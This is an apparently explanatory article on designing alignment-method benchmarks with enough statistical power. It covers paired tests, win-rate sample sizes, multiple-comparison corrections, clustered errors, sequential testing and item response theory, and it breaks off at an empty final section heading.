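# Designing alignment evaluations with enough statistical power to tell training methods apart

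## What it means to compare alignment methods on a benchmark

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues passages well but answers questions poorly. An alignment method is a training procedure, applied after pretraining, that shapes the model's behaviour, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses and how it phrases replies. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. To support a new one, they usually train one copy of a model with the old method and another with the new. They then run both copies on a benchmark, which is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses, and report that the copy trained with the new method scores a few points higher.

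Whether a difference of a few points between methods means anything depends on how noisy the measurement is. On some benchmarks, a real gain of that size would be indistinguishable from luck.

### One comparison from start to finish

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a recipe that many papers share. It started with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. The examples came from UltraChat, a collection of about 200,000 conversations. The fine-tuned model was then trained on preference data, in which each prompt comes with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

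The methods differ in this second stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. A coefficient, β, scales that comparison. The variants change part of this formula. SimPO drops the frozen copy and corrects for the length of each response, while KTO uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. LSC-DPO, which Qu and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO formula and adjusts β during training. Some of these changes take only a line or two of code, which is one reason to expect small gaps between the methods' benchmark scores.

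*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the older route in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. PPO is the classic algorithm for this last step, and GRPO is a simpler one that rates each response against others to the same prompt.

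A benchmark comparison isolates the effect of the training method only if everything else is held fixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used the same model family, optimizer and learning-rate schedule throughout and, within the DPO family, changed only the loss function, the formula that training minimises. This kind of control is difficult because methods have settings of their own, and a badly tuned rival is easy to beat. *AdaDPO* (2026) tries sixteen combinations of learning rate and β and reports the best result for each method. This gives every method a fair chance, but it also gives each one sixteen chances to score well by luck. Qu and colleagues instead narrowed down the settings for their own method on separate development data before the main evaluation.

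After training, each model answers the same prompts under the same generation settings. A judge or a program scores the responses, and the researchers average each model's scores and compare the averages. They report the difference between two averages in the abstract.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Papers on DPO variants rely heavily on benchmarks in which a judge, usually a strong language model, picks the better of two responses. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares the model's response to each prompt with a fixed reference response, and the model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), for example, used responses from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, as the reference on all 805 prompts. Such a benchmark therefore compares two alignment methods only indirectly, by the difference between their win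 rates against the reference.

Judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts for response length. Many of these papers also use MT-Bench, where the judge grades each response in a two-turn conversation from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with another model's response.

Other benchmarks use a program to score responses. IFEval prompts include requirements that code can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Li's main test, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems, and a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. A program always gives the same response the same score, which removes one source of noise from the comparison. It can still make systematic errors, such as failing a correct answer under strict matching because the format is unexpected. A program also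 cannot check whether a reply was helpful or tactful, which is often what an alignment method is meant to improve.

The third kind is human voting. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. There is no fixed list of items. Visitors write the prompts and judge the responses, so votes vary with both the prompt and the judge.

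*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) treats human votes comparing two models as a test of one number, the probability p that a randomly drawn voter prefers model B to model A, leaving ties aside. If the models are equally good, p is 50%. The distance of p from 50% is the preference margin, and smaller margins take more votes to detect. The same description fits any benchmark where a judge directly compares two methods' responses.

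### 52 against 50

A small example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the statistical definitions. A benchmark has 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right, and model B gets 52. Is B better?

One method does beat the other on those hundred questions, by two. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that if those questions were all that mattered, the gap would be a fact and there would be nothing to test. But hardly anyone cares about those particular hundred. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states the usual assumption that the items are a random draw from a much larger population of similar items, and that the real interest is in how the models would do on that population. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the items in the benchmark "benchmark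 accuracy" and performance on all the items like them "generalized accuracy". Anyone who recommends an alignment method to other people is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

The standard error measures how far a score on a sample typically lies from the score on the whole population. For a share p of n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 50% of 100 items comes to 5 percentage points. So model A, with no change to the model at all, could quite ordinarily score 45 or 55 on another hundred questions. The difference between A and B carries the noise of both scores, and its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. (That treats the two scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which analyses the differences item by item, will usually bring the figure down. The cruder version is enough for now.)

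The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from 12 points in favour of A to 16 points in favour of B. Two models of equal ability would show a gap of two or more points, in either direction, about four times in five.

By convention, a difference counts as significant only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is roughly 14 points in this example. Under that rule, a comparison of two equal models will produce a false positive 5% of the time. Half of those false positives favor the new variant, so about one in forty variants that are only equal to the method they modify will test as "significantly better". In a field with dozens of variants, some published improvements should be false positives.

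The opposite error is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Suppose that B is 2 points better across the whole population. The hundred-question test then has a power of about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result if the models were identical. Power rises to 11% for a true difference of 5 points and 30% for 10 points. It reaches 80%, the level researchers conventionally ask for, only at around 20 points, which is the test's minimum detectable effect. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the significance threshold and the 0.84 needed for 80% of samples to exceed it.

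The researchers could have calculated all this about the hundred-question test before they trained anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing the power analysis before the evaluation.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true difference is 2 points and only gaps above 14 count as significant, then every significant result in B's favour overstates B's advantage at least sevenfold. About one significant result in five would favour A, the worse model. Lee stresses that an inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two models are equal. Given the interval above, the data are compatible with B being 15 points better.

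The arithmetic is similar when a judge compares A and B head to head. If B wins 52 of 100 comparisons, its win rate is 2 points above an even split, with a standard error of 5 points. B's true win rate would have to be about 64% for 100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage.

### Where the noise comes from

Suppose the researchers now repeat the comparison several times and change one ingredient each time.

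They might draw a hundred fresh items. The scores will change because the new set has a different mix of easy and hard items, and this variation is called data noise. Or they might keep the items and have both models answer again. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass an item once and fail it the next time, which is prediction noise. If a judge does the scoring, they can also keep the responses and ask for a second verdict. Any changes in the verdicts are judge noise. Finally, they can retrain both models with a different random seed, the number that fixes the order of the training examples and other chance elements of training. The new models will differ somewhat from the old ones although the methods are the same, and this difference is called run-to-run variation.

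Judge bias persists however many items the benchmark has. A judge that favours long answers does so throughout, and repeating its judgments only measures its preferences more precisely.

An ordinary error bar covers only some of this variation. Researchers compute it from the spread of scores across items. Each item has its own randomly generated answer and, where there is a judge, its own verdict, so the spread combines data noise, prediction noise and judge noise. It cannot reflect anything that all the items share, and all hundred of B's answers come from one training run. If another seed would have produced a model that scores 47, researchers could not tell from these hundred scores. Wang explains that the randomness in answering acts on each item separately, while a training seed can shift the scores on many items in the same direction at once.

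Every item is also scored by the same judge with the same instructions, so adding items does not reduce the error those choices introduce. The confidence interval narrows around a number that may be as far off as before, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a framework around the error that such intervals leave out.

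Some papers report a different kind of error bar. They run the benchmark several times on the same items and give the spread of the averages, as Lambert does for Olmo 3, a family of open models, with three runs for each model. Repeated runs are a sensible way to find out how much a benchmark score varies from run to run. But they capture only prediction noise (plus judge noise, where there is a judge), and Wang objects to using them as the sole measure of uncertainty because they ignore data noise. In the true-or-false example, two models that each gave the same answers on every run would have a spread of zero, but scores of 52 and 50 would still not show which model was better. A "±1" in one paper may therefore measure a different kind of noise from a "±1" in another.

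Run-to-run variation matters more here than in most evaluations because the claim is about methods, not particular models. A company choosing between two finished models doesn't need to care whether one is better because of a lucky seed, since it will deploy that same model. Lambert describes how training teams take advantage of this by running several seeds on their best settings and keeping the strongest model. But someone who claims that method B beats method A is predicting what will happen when other people train other models with it, and those people won't benefit from the original lucky seed. With one run per method, the sample size for that claim is one per method, however many items the benchmark has.

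### Four views of where the money should go

Every source of noise has a remedy, and the remedies draw on the same budget. Items cost money to write and check, answers and verdicts cost computing time or fees, and training needs expensive hardware. (Qu and colleagues' runs on the main preference data each took under two hours on four H200s, high-end Nvidia chips. That is modest for training and still a lot to pay for one more data point.)

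There are four views on what to spend an evaluation budget on first. The first is more items, with the models compared item by item, and Miller and Kotawala work out how much this helps. The second is better items, because a prompt that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot separate two methods. This approach uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing. The third is less noise per item, achieved by collecting several answers to each prompt and several verdicts on each answer. Wang argues for averaging over answers, and Messing for spreading the verdicts over different judges. The fourth is more training runs, because even careful scoring of a single run cannot show how much a method's results vary between runs. Li, for example, trained twenty DPO variants with five seeds each. A good design usually combines all four to some degree,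 but money spent on a thousand new prompts cannot go to a second training run, and the better choice depends on which source of noise is largest in the comparison.

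## First view: use more items and compare models item by item

On the first view, researchers fail to separate alignment methods mainly because their benchmarks have too few items and their statistical test ignores that both models answered the same ones. Both problems are easy to fix by the standards of this field, because adding items doesn't require retraining any models, and a test that compares the models item by item needs no extra data.

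The argument predates DPO. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest improvement that each test in GLUE, which was a standard suite of language-understanding tests, could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the improvements that papers claimed. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. Some of the larger tests did better. QNLI, with 5,463 items, could detect 0.55 points, and the average claimed improvement was 1.31. Overall, Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of the comparisons.

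Miller adapted the statistics to large language models in 2024 and concluded that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. In 2026, Kotawala applied the same formulas to public leaderboards to work out how many items would have been needed to detect each displayed gap. None of these works is specifically about alignment methods, and Kotawala's leaderboard data cover only right-or-wrong answers. The arithmetic carries over to judged benchmarks, but none of these works demonstrates it on them.

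### How many items a gap needs

Suppose models A and B answer the same N items, and D is B's score minus A's on each item. With right-or-wrong scoring, D is 1 when only B is right, −1 when only A is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The average of D is the observed gap between the models. If σ is the standard deviation of D across items, the gap has a standard error of σ/√N.

As in the hundred-question example, 80% power takes a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which here is 2.80 σ/√N. Solving for N gives the required number of items:

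N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap)²

Solving for the gap instead gives the minimum detectable effect of a benchmark that already exists:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × σ / √N

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items. That is why small improvements are so expensive to confirm. But halving σ cuts the number to a quarter, and σ depends on how similarly the two models behave:

σ² = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

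Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The same items tend to be hard for different models. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty, and the last term in the formula measures how much this reduces the noise. For two models of about equal accuracy, a paired comparison needs only (1 − ρ) times as many items as a test that treats the scores as independent.

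Kotawala works through a case in which one model gets 65% of items right, the other gets 60%, and the correlation is 0.30. The two variances are 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Subtracting the correlation term of 0.14 from their sum gives a σ² of about 0.327. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.05², or 1,028 items. Detecting the same 5-point gap would take 1,468 items with no correlation and about 290 with a correlation of 0.80.

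Two DPO variants that share a starting model and training data should agree on many items, so their correlation may well be towards the high end. But prediction noise lowers the correlation, because each model's answers are sampled independently. Miller's best-known figure, 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no prediction noise. With one sampled answer per question and the prediction noise from another of Miller's examples, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

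An easy mistake halves the required number of items. Kotawala describes a researcher who has only a calculator for independent samples, enters 65% and 60%, and gets 736 items. Remembering that pairing helps, the researcher multiplies by (1 − 0.30) and gets 515. But 736 reflects the variance of only one model's score, and the difference between two scores includes the variance of both. Kotawala traces the 736 to a standard textbook formula and says that two popular tools, G*Power and R's pwr package, also return it. Conventions vary between programs and between functions, so it is worth testing a tool on this example before trusting it. A result near 1,471 already counts both variances, and multiplying it by 0.70 gives the correct 1,030. Kotawala does not claim to have found the mistake in published evaluations.

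### Counting only the disagreements

When items are scored right or wrong, only those on which models A and B disagree contribute to the gap between their scores. McNemar's test, published in 1947, counts the items that only A got right and those that only B got right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their total.

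In Kotawala's example, the models should disagree on about 339 of the 1,028 items, with the better one winning 195 and the worse one 144. The difference is 51, and the square root of 339 is 18.4, so the expected result is 2.8 standard deviations from an even split, which matches the earlier calculation.

When the gap is small, σ² is almost equal to the share of items on which the models disagree. If d is that share, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.80 × √(d/N). Card and colleagues imagine a new model that is 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one and agrees with it on 90% of items. The new model alone is right on 6% of items, and the old model alone on 4%. With 500 items, a test has about 25% power, and the gaps that reach significance are on average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, power is close to 80% and that ratio falls to 1.1. If the models agreed on 97.5%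 of items, 500 items would be enough to reach similar power.

So a benchmark's minimum detectable effect depends on which two models are being compared. For example, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that one type of change improved accuracy by 3.0 points and another by 3.5. The evidence for the smaller gain was stronger because the systems in that comparison disagreed on far fewer items.

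High agreement between models does not make up for having very few items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them, or about twelve items per pair. *PolyRoute* uses a stricter error rate of 1% and reports a minimum detectable effect of 3.6 points, while the largest gap among the five systems is 2.8 points. At the usual 5%, the formula gives 3.0 points, which is still larger than that gap.

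### When a judge picks the winner

The version for a direct win rate is simpler still. Each verdict already compares the two models on one prompt, so the comparison is paired from the outset. If the models are equally good, the win rate over n verdicts has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Setting the preference margin equal to 2.80 of these standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1.96 / margin²

for 80% power. (The 1.96 is 7.85 divided by 4. Its resemblance to the significance threshold is a coincidence.) For 90% power, Lee gives 2.63 / margin². To three significant figures, the requirements are:

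| True win rate | Preference margin | Verdicts for 80% power | Verdicts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 |

These counts include only decisive verdicts, so if the judge calls a tie on one prompt in five, the 785 verdicts in the second row take about 980 prompts. They are also best-case figures, because they assume that the verdicts are independent. Researchers cannot expect to reduce them much by changing how they divide the verdicts among types of prompt, since Lee shows that this gains little when every type is about equally informative.

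The earlier formula applies to benchmarks that compare each model with a fixed reference, as AlpacaEval does. For two models with win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,100 prompts. This figure is not directly comparable with the 785 in the table, because a model whose win rate against the reference is 5 points higher than another's will not necessarily win 55% of direct comparisons between the two.

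### Kotawala's check of two leaderboards

Kotawala took five open models with seven or eight billion parameters from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and compared every pair on four tests. That made 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala calculated how many items a test would need to detect a gap of the observed size, and called the pair unresolved if the actual test had fewer.

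Eleven of the 40 pairs were unresolved, and whether a pair was resolved depended almost entirely on the size of the gap. All seven pairs within 2 points of each other were unresolved, as were four of the ten between 2 and 5 points apart. Every pair more than 5 points apart was resolved. Alignment papers often report gaps small enough for this check to fail.

The second leaderboard used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions. Among its top ten models, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved. Even a benchmark more than ten times the size Miller recommends could not separate models 0.1 or 0.2 points apart.

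On the first leaderboard, the paired test needed fewer items than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15, and by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.75 for the middle half of the model pairs. This reduction applies only to researchers who would otherwise treat the two models' scores as independent. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

Computing power from the gap an experiment happened to observe is circular, because the result only restates the p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between two equal models. On any benchmark, a gap that just reaches significance is 1.96 standard errors wide, so the calculated requirement is always about twice the number of items used. In one of Kotawala's pairs, Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 items. The p-value was 0.049,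 and the formula gives a requirement of 20,255 items. Card and colleagues advise against power calculations of this kind for the same reason.

Kotawala concedes that the ratio adds nothing to the p-value for a single pair, but defends it as a guide to designing benchmarks, because it gives the number of items needed to detect gaps like those observed. That is a fair use, but the counts of unresolved pairs are easy to misread, because a pair can be "unresolved" even when its difference is statistically significant. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs, ultiima-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, has a p-value of 0.007. An ordinary significance test fails to distinguish three of the nine neighbouring pairs.

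The gap observed in a pilot is also a poor basis for choosing the sample size. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and gives an example in which a 56% win rate over 50 judgments implies that the full study needs 731. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study could need as few as 70 judgments, and if the models are equal, no number would be enough.

Researchers can avoid the circle by choosing the gap before they collect any data. It might be the smallest improvement that would persuade someone to switch methods, or the typical improvement in earlier papers, which Card and colleagues estimated by regression. Researchers can then calculate the minimum detectable effect from just the number of items and the rate of disagreement, and they can estimate that rate from development data. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, Card and colleagues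 found a correlation of 0.99 between how often pairs of models agreed on the development items and on the test items.

Plans made this way seem to work. Nineteen SQuAD submissions beat the previous best on the development items by a large enough margin that their predicted power was at least 80%. Fourteen of them (74%) then improved significantly on the test. For three pairs of leaderboard models, Kotawala drew repeated samples of the prescribed size and detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

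### Many comparisons

The calculations so far concern a single test. Suppose a paper compares ten new variants with DPO and none of them differs from it. If the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one came out significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten must reach significance at 0.5%. This lowers power unless the benchmark grows, but the number of items needed rises slowly. Ten comparisons need about 1.7 times as many items as one, twenty need 1.9 times, and forty need 2.1 times. Holm's version applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest, so it detects at least as many differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance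 of having any. With the Bonferroni correction, Kotawala's count of unresolved pairs on the first leaderboard rises from 11 to 14 of 40.

Researchers should decide which comparisons to include in a correction for multiple testing before they see the results. A ranking of ten models contains nine neighbouring pairs but 45 pairs in all. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on MMLU, a 14,042-question exam, and corrected for all 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, and the largest of these three was 1.3 points. Only the models' overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might well have separated more of the models.

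### Related items

The formulas also assume that items are drawn independently. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into many languages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several answers wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for a real model was three times the ordinary one. The test therefore estimated that model's score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would have.

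If the differences between two models cluster within groups of items, the number of items needed to compare them grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation between differences within a group. Even a tiny r matters when groups are large. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, r was only 0.036, but the required number of items rose from 433 to 13,621 because the 6.6-point gap between them came largely from particular subjects. Accounting for the grouping raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six, out of nine neighbouring pairs.

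This correction is right if the claim extends to subjects the exam left out, as recommendations of alignment methods usually do. If the claim is only about those 14 subjects, differences between them are not sampling error, and the count of four needs no correction. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Kotawala found five unresolved pairs after splitting each subject in half, and all nine unresolved after grouping the questions by difficulty.

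### Repeated looks

A researcher who scores 200 prompts, narrowly misses significance, then adds 200 more and tests again is more likely to get a false positive than one who tests only once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed to be wrong in 5% of evaluations produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of them.

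One remedy is to schedule the looks at the data in advance and divide the allowed false-positive rate among them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models fail to mention, tests in stages under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires very strong evidence at the early looks and leaves most of the allowed 5% for the last.

Another option is to use a test that remains valid however often researchers check the results. Khosravi and Huo describe theirs as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every item, stakes a fixed fraction of it on model B outscoring model A. If B is no better, the bets don't favor the gambler, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore declare B better as soon as the money reaches twenty units.

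It is less clear how much this freedom reduces statistical power. In Kotawala's simulations, a similar test needed about twice as many items, on average, as a test with a fixed sample size. Khosravi and Huo report that their method loses little power when researchers check the results only once, halfway through or later. The findings probably differ partly because Khosravi and Huo mainly rank models on a fixed set of items, where uncertainty disappears as the items run out, while Kotawala is concerned with a larger population of items.

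*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the Bayesian principle that conclusions depend on the data and the prior, not on why someone stopped collecting data. It recommends stopping once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. This is sensible for describing how well a model performs, and far safer than stopping once the result is favourable. However, it does not guarantee a limit on how often researchers testing many new variants will report false improvements.

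### Small benchmarks

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve, but with few items the average may not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did worse. If a model answers every question correctly, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

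Clustered standard errors, paired intervals and the bootstrap also failed on small samples. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed items, and many researchers use it when they distrust the standard formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons and grouped items. Their title warns against fewer than "a few hundred" items, but they deliberately set no cut-off. Kotawala's simulations suggest that 500 items are usually enough. With that many, five versions of the paired test all had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of 5%.

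For a paired test, though, the number of disagreements has to be large. Two similar models that differ on 4% of 300 items disagree on only twelve, and only those twelve are informative. Researchers can then calculate the exact probability of the split from the coin-toss model instead of using the bell curve. With twelve disagreements, one model has to win at least ten for the result to be significant.

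*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, shows how having few disagreements limits power. With nine disagreements, a test has 80% power only if the true split is at least 91% to 9%. In light of such figures, *Qistas* expanded its test of one-sided refusals from 30 pairs of prompts to 50. Even with 50 pairs, the test can reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if at least 60% of the pairs produce a disagreement.

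## Second view: choose items that carry more information

On the second view, the number of items is a poor guide to what a benchmark can detect. Only items that one model passes and the other fails help distinguish the two, so items that both are certain to pass or certain to fail add nothing. A few hundred items on which the models are likely to differ can therefore work better than several thousand poorly chosen ones.

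Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest commercial systems. Despite this range, and excluding six reward models, every model gave the same answer on 1,685 items (8%), and that answer was usually correct. Two models of similar ability would agree on far more items.

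Deleting such items saves money but does not increase power. Suppose models A and B both pass the same 600 items on a benchmark of 1,000, and B passes 20 more items than A overall. Deleting those 600 raises B's lead from 2 points to 5, but the models still disagree on the same items, so the p-value does not change. Power increases only if researchers replace the 600 with items on which the models might disagree. To find such items in advance, researchers need to predict how a model of a given ability will do on a given item, and they can use item response theory (IRT) to do this.

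### The two-parameter model

IRT puts language models and items on a single scale. Each language model has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. In the two-parameter version, the probability that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply P rises around that point. If a is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model two units above it passes 88% of the time. If a is 2, a model only one unit above passes 88% of the time. If a is 0, every model passes half the time, so the item can't tell them apart.

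To estimate these numbers, researchers start from a table of many models' passes and failures and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A gap of 0.2 is then a fifth of a standard deviation. Once researchers know the items' difficulties and discriminations, they can place a new model on the same scale by testing it on any subset of the items, provided that those values hold for that model too.

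IRT does not directly give extra credit for passing hard items. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, proves that if all items have the same discrimination, the number of passes contains all the information in the results about ability. Two models with 60 passes each therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one passed harder items. If discriminations differ, the best score is a weighted count, in which each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Difficulty does not affect these weights, but it does determine which items are worth including.

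The weights can matter a good deal in practice. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder items, which here were also more discriminating.

### Item information and test information

A useful item is one on which a small change in ability produces a large change in the expected score, relative to the noise. In the two-parameter model, the expected score changes with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single result is P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

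item information = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information reaches its maximum, a²/4, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. An item with a discrimination (a) of 1 has an information of 0.25 at that point, but only 0.105 for a model two units stronger or weaker.

The test information function is the sum of the items' information at each ability, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by its square root. For example, 400 items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to a model's ability have a total information of 100, which gives a standard error of 0.10. For a model whose ability is two units higher, the same items have a total information of 42 and give a standard error of 0.15.

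So a benchmark can be precise for some models and imprecise for others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the extreme case, in which a model's ability is far above every item's difficulty, so P approaches 1 and the information approaches zero. A single reliability figure averaged over all models can hide this, and the benchmark may be least reliable for the models people most want to compare.

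### How many items separate two abilities

Suppose that models A and B take N items with an average information of Ī. Each ability estimate has a variance of 1/(N × Ī), so the difference between the two has a standard error of √(2/(N × Ī)). As before, 80% power requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N = 15.7 / (gap² × Ī)

where 15.7 is twice 7.85, the square of 2.80. Take a gap of 0.2. With a discrimination of 1 and perfect aim, Ī is 0.25 and the test needs about 1,570 items. If the items are two units too easy or too hard, it needs about 3,740. With a discrimination of 2 and perfect aim, Ī is 1, and about 390 items are enough.

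However, matching an item's difficulty to the models being tested matters more when its discrimination is high. If items with a discrimination of 2 are two units too easy or too hard, the test needs about 5,600 of them, more than it would need with the less discriminating items. The response curve for an item with a discrimination of 2 is steep near the item's difficulty but nearly flat elsewhere, so beyond about 1.7 units from that difficulty, the item provides less information than one with a discrimination of 1.

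When the gap is small and the items have equal discrimination, the IRT formula is the paired formula from the first view in different units. On perfectly aimed items with a discrimination of 1, an ability gap of 0.2 means that one model passes 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%. The difference between their scores on an item has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the paired formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², again 1,570. More generally, the accuracy gap is about a × P(1 − P) times the ability gap, and the variance of the difference is about 2P(1 − P), with P(1 − P) averaged over items in both. Substituting these into the paired formula gives the IRT formula.

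IRT scoring therefore adds precision only when items differ in discrimination, because a weighted count of correct answers is then more precise than a plain one. If half the items have a discrimination of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, all with perfect aim, a test of plain accuracy needs 1,570 items and a weighted one needs 1,256. Larger gains have to come from choosing better items.

Researchers also can't multiply these gains by the savings from pairing. If every item is equally hard, there is no shared variation in difficulty for pairing to remove, and the correlation between two models' scores falls to zero under the IRT model. Both formulas give 1,570 above because they treat the models' results on an item as independent given ability and difficulty. Two models trained from the same starting point will often agree more than this assumption implies, and the paired formula will then give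 a smaller number of items if researchers use the models' actual rate of disagreement.

### How widely difficulty should vary

Matching item difficulty exactly to the models' abilities requires knowing those abilities before testing. Researchers can guard against a wrong guess by including items of varied difficulty, but some of those items are wasted if the guess is right. The table gives the number of items needed to detect a gap of 0.2, assuming all items have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties follow a bell curve with the standard deviation in the first column.

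| Spread of difficulty (SD) | Models at the centre of the test | Models 2 units away | Models 3 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 | 3,740 | 8,690 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 3,390 | 6,560 |
| 2 | 2,590 | 3,490 | 5,040 |
| 3 | 3,420 | 4,040 | 4,990 |

When the models are at the centre, spreads of 1, 2 and 3 units require 1.21, 1.65 and 2.18 times as many items as placing every item at the centre. A spread of 1 adds relatively few items, but it doesn't protect much against a wrong guess. If the models are two units from the centre, it saves only about a tenth of the items. A spread of 2 requires more items when the guess is right, but saves two-fifths of the items when the guess is wrong by three units. A spread of 3 is hard to justify, since it barely improves on a spread of 2 even at that distance.

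Items that discriminate more need a narrower spread. If every item's discrimination doubles, a spread of 1 increases the number of items needed by the same proportion as a spread of 2 does in the table, so a test that needs 390 perfectly aimed items would need about 650.

In alignment research, uncertainty about the models' abilities is often modest. The new and old methods start from the same model, whose ability researchers can measure before training, and the gaps between methods tend to be small. Researchers can therefore centre the item difficulties slightly above the starting model's ability and use a spread of about 1. A public benchmark has to work for models of very different abilities, so it needs a wider range of difficulties, which makes it less efficient for any one comparison.

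### Guessing floors and ceilings

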